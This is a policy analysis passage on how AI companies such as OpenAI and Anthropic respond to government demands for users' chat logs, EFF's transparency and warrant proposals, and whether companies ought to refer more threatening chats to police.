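Croner's main argument does not transfer well to AI companies. He defends procedures that a court approves every year, and he relies on a foreign intelligence exception that would rarely apply to an ordinary American user's chats. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality, but no court approves its rules. Even under Section 702, the benefits of searching for Americans' communications are in doubt. Maloney cites the oversight board's 2023 finding that the agencies had not shown these searches to be nearly as valuable as the program as a whole.

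EFF thinks the government should always need a judge's approval to get chats, and its proposals are written specifically for AI companies. It asks them to promise to fight bulk demands and warn users, and to publish how many demands they receive, with a separate count of bulk ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of what EFF asks. Both promise to warn users, with exceptions, and both publish the number of demands they receive. Anthropic also says it will challenge or reject demands that are too broad, which is close to EFF's first request but isn't a promise to go to court. Neither company's report for the second half of 2025 counts bulk demands separately. The companies could easily add that count, and the public would then know when the first bulk demand arrived.

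EFF's proposals would deal well with the Denver police but do nothing about the company's own investigator. A company can't apply for a search warrant, and no judge has the job of approving its searches. The proposals also don't cover chats that the company voluntarily sends to the police.

The Canadian ministers pressed OpenAI to do more to prevent attacks, and the OpenAI employees who raised alarms wanted it to tell the police about more threats it finds. The Tumbler Ridge case supports their position, since the police could not have known about the banned account unless OpenAI told them. In the letter, O'Leary offers to work with the Canadian government and other companies on best practices for referrals, which would at least give reviewers at different companies similar standards.

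A duty to report more could send the police too many harmless chats. Under the existing duty to report child sexual abuse material, OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, compared with roughly two referrals a day to law enforcement. The same volume of reports about threats would contain far more mistakes, because abuse images are illegal in themselves, while most violent talk is fiction, anger or curiosity. How many cases OpenAI should refer depends mainly on how many of its past referrals involved somebody who was really planning an attack, and the company has not published that.
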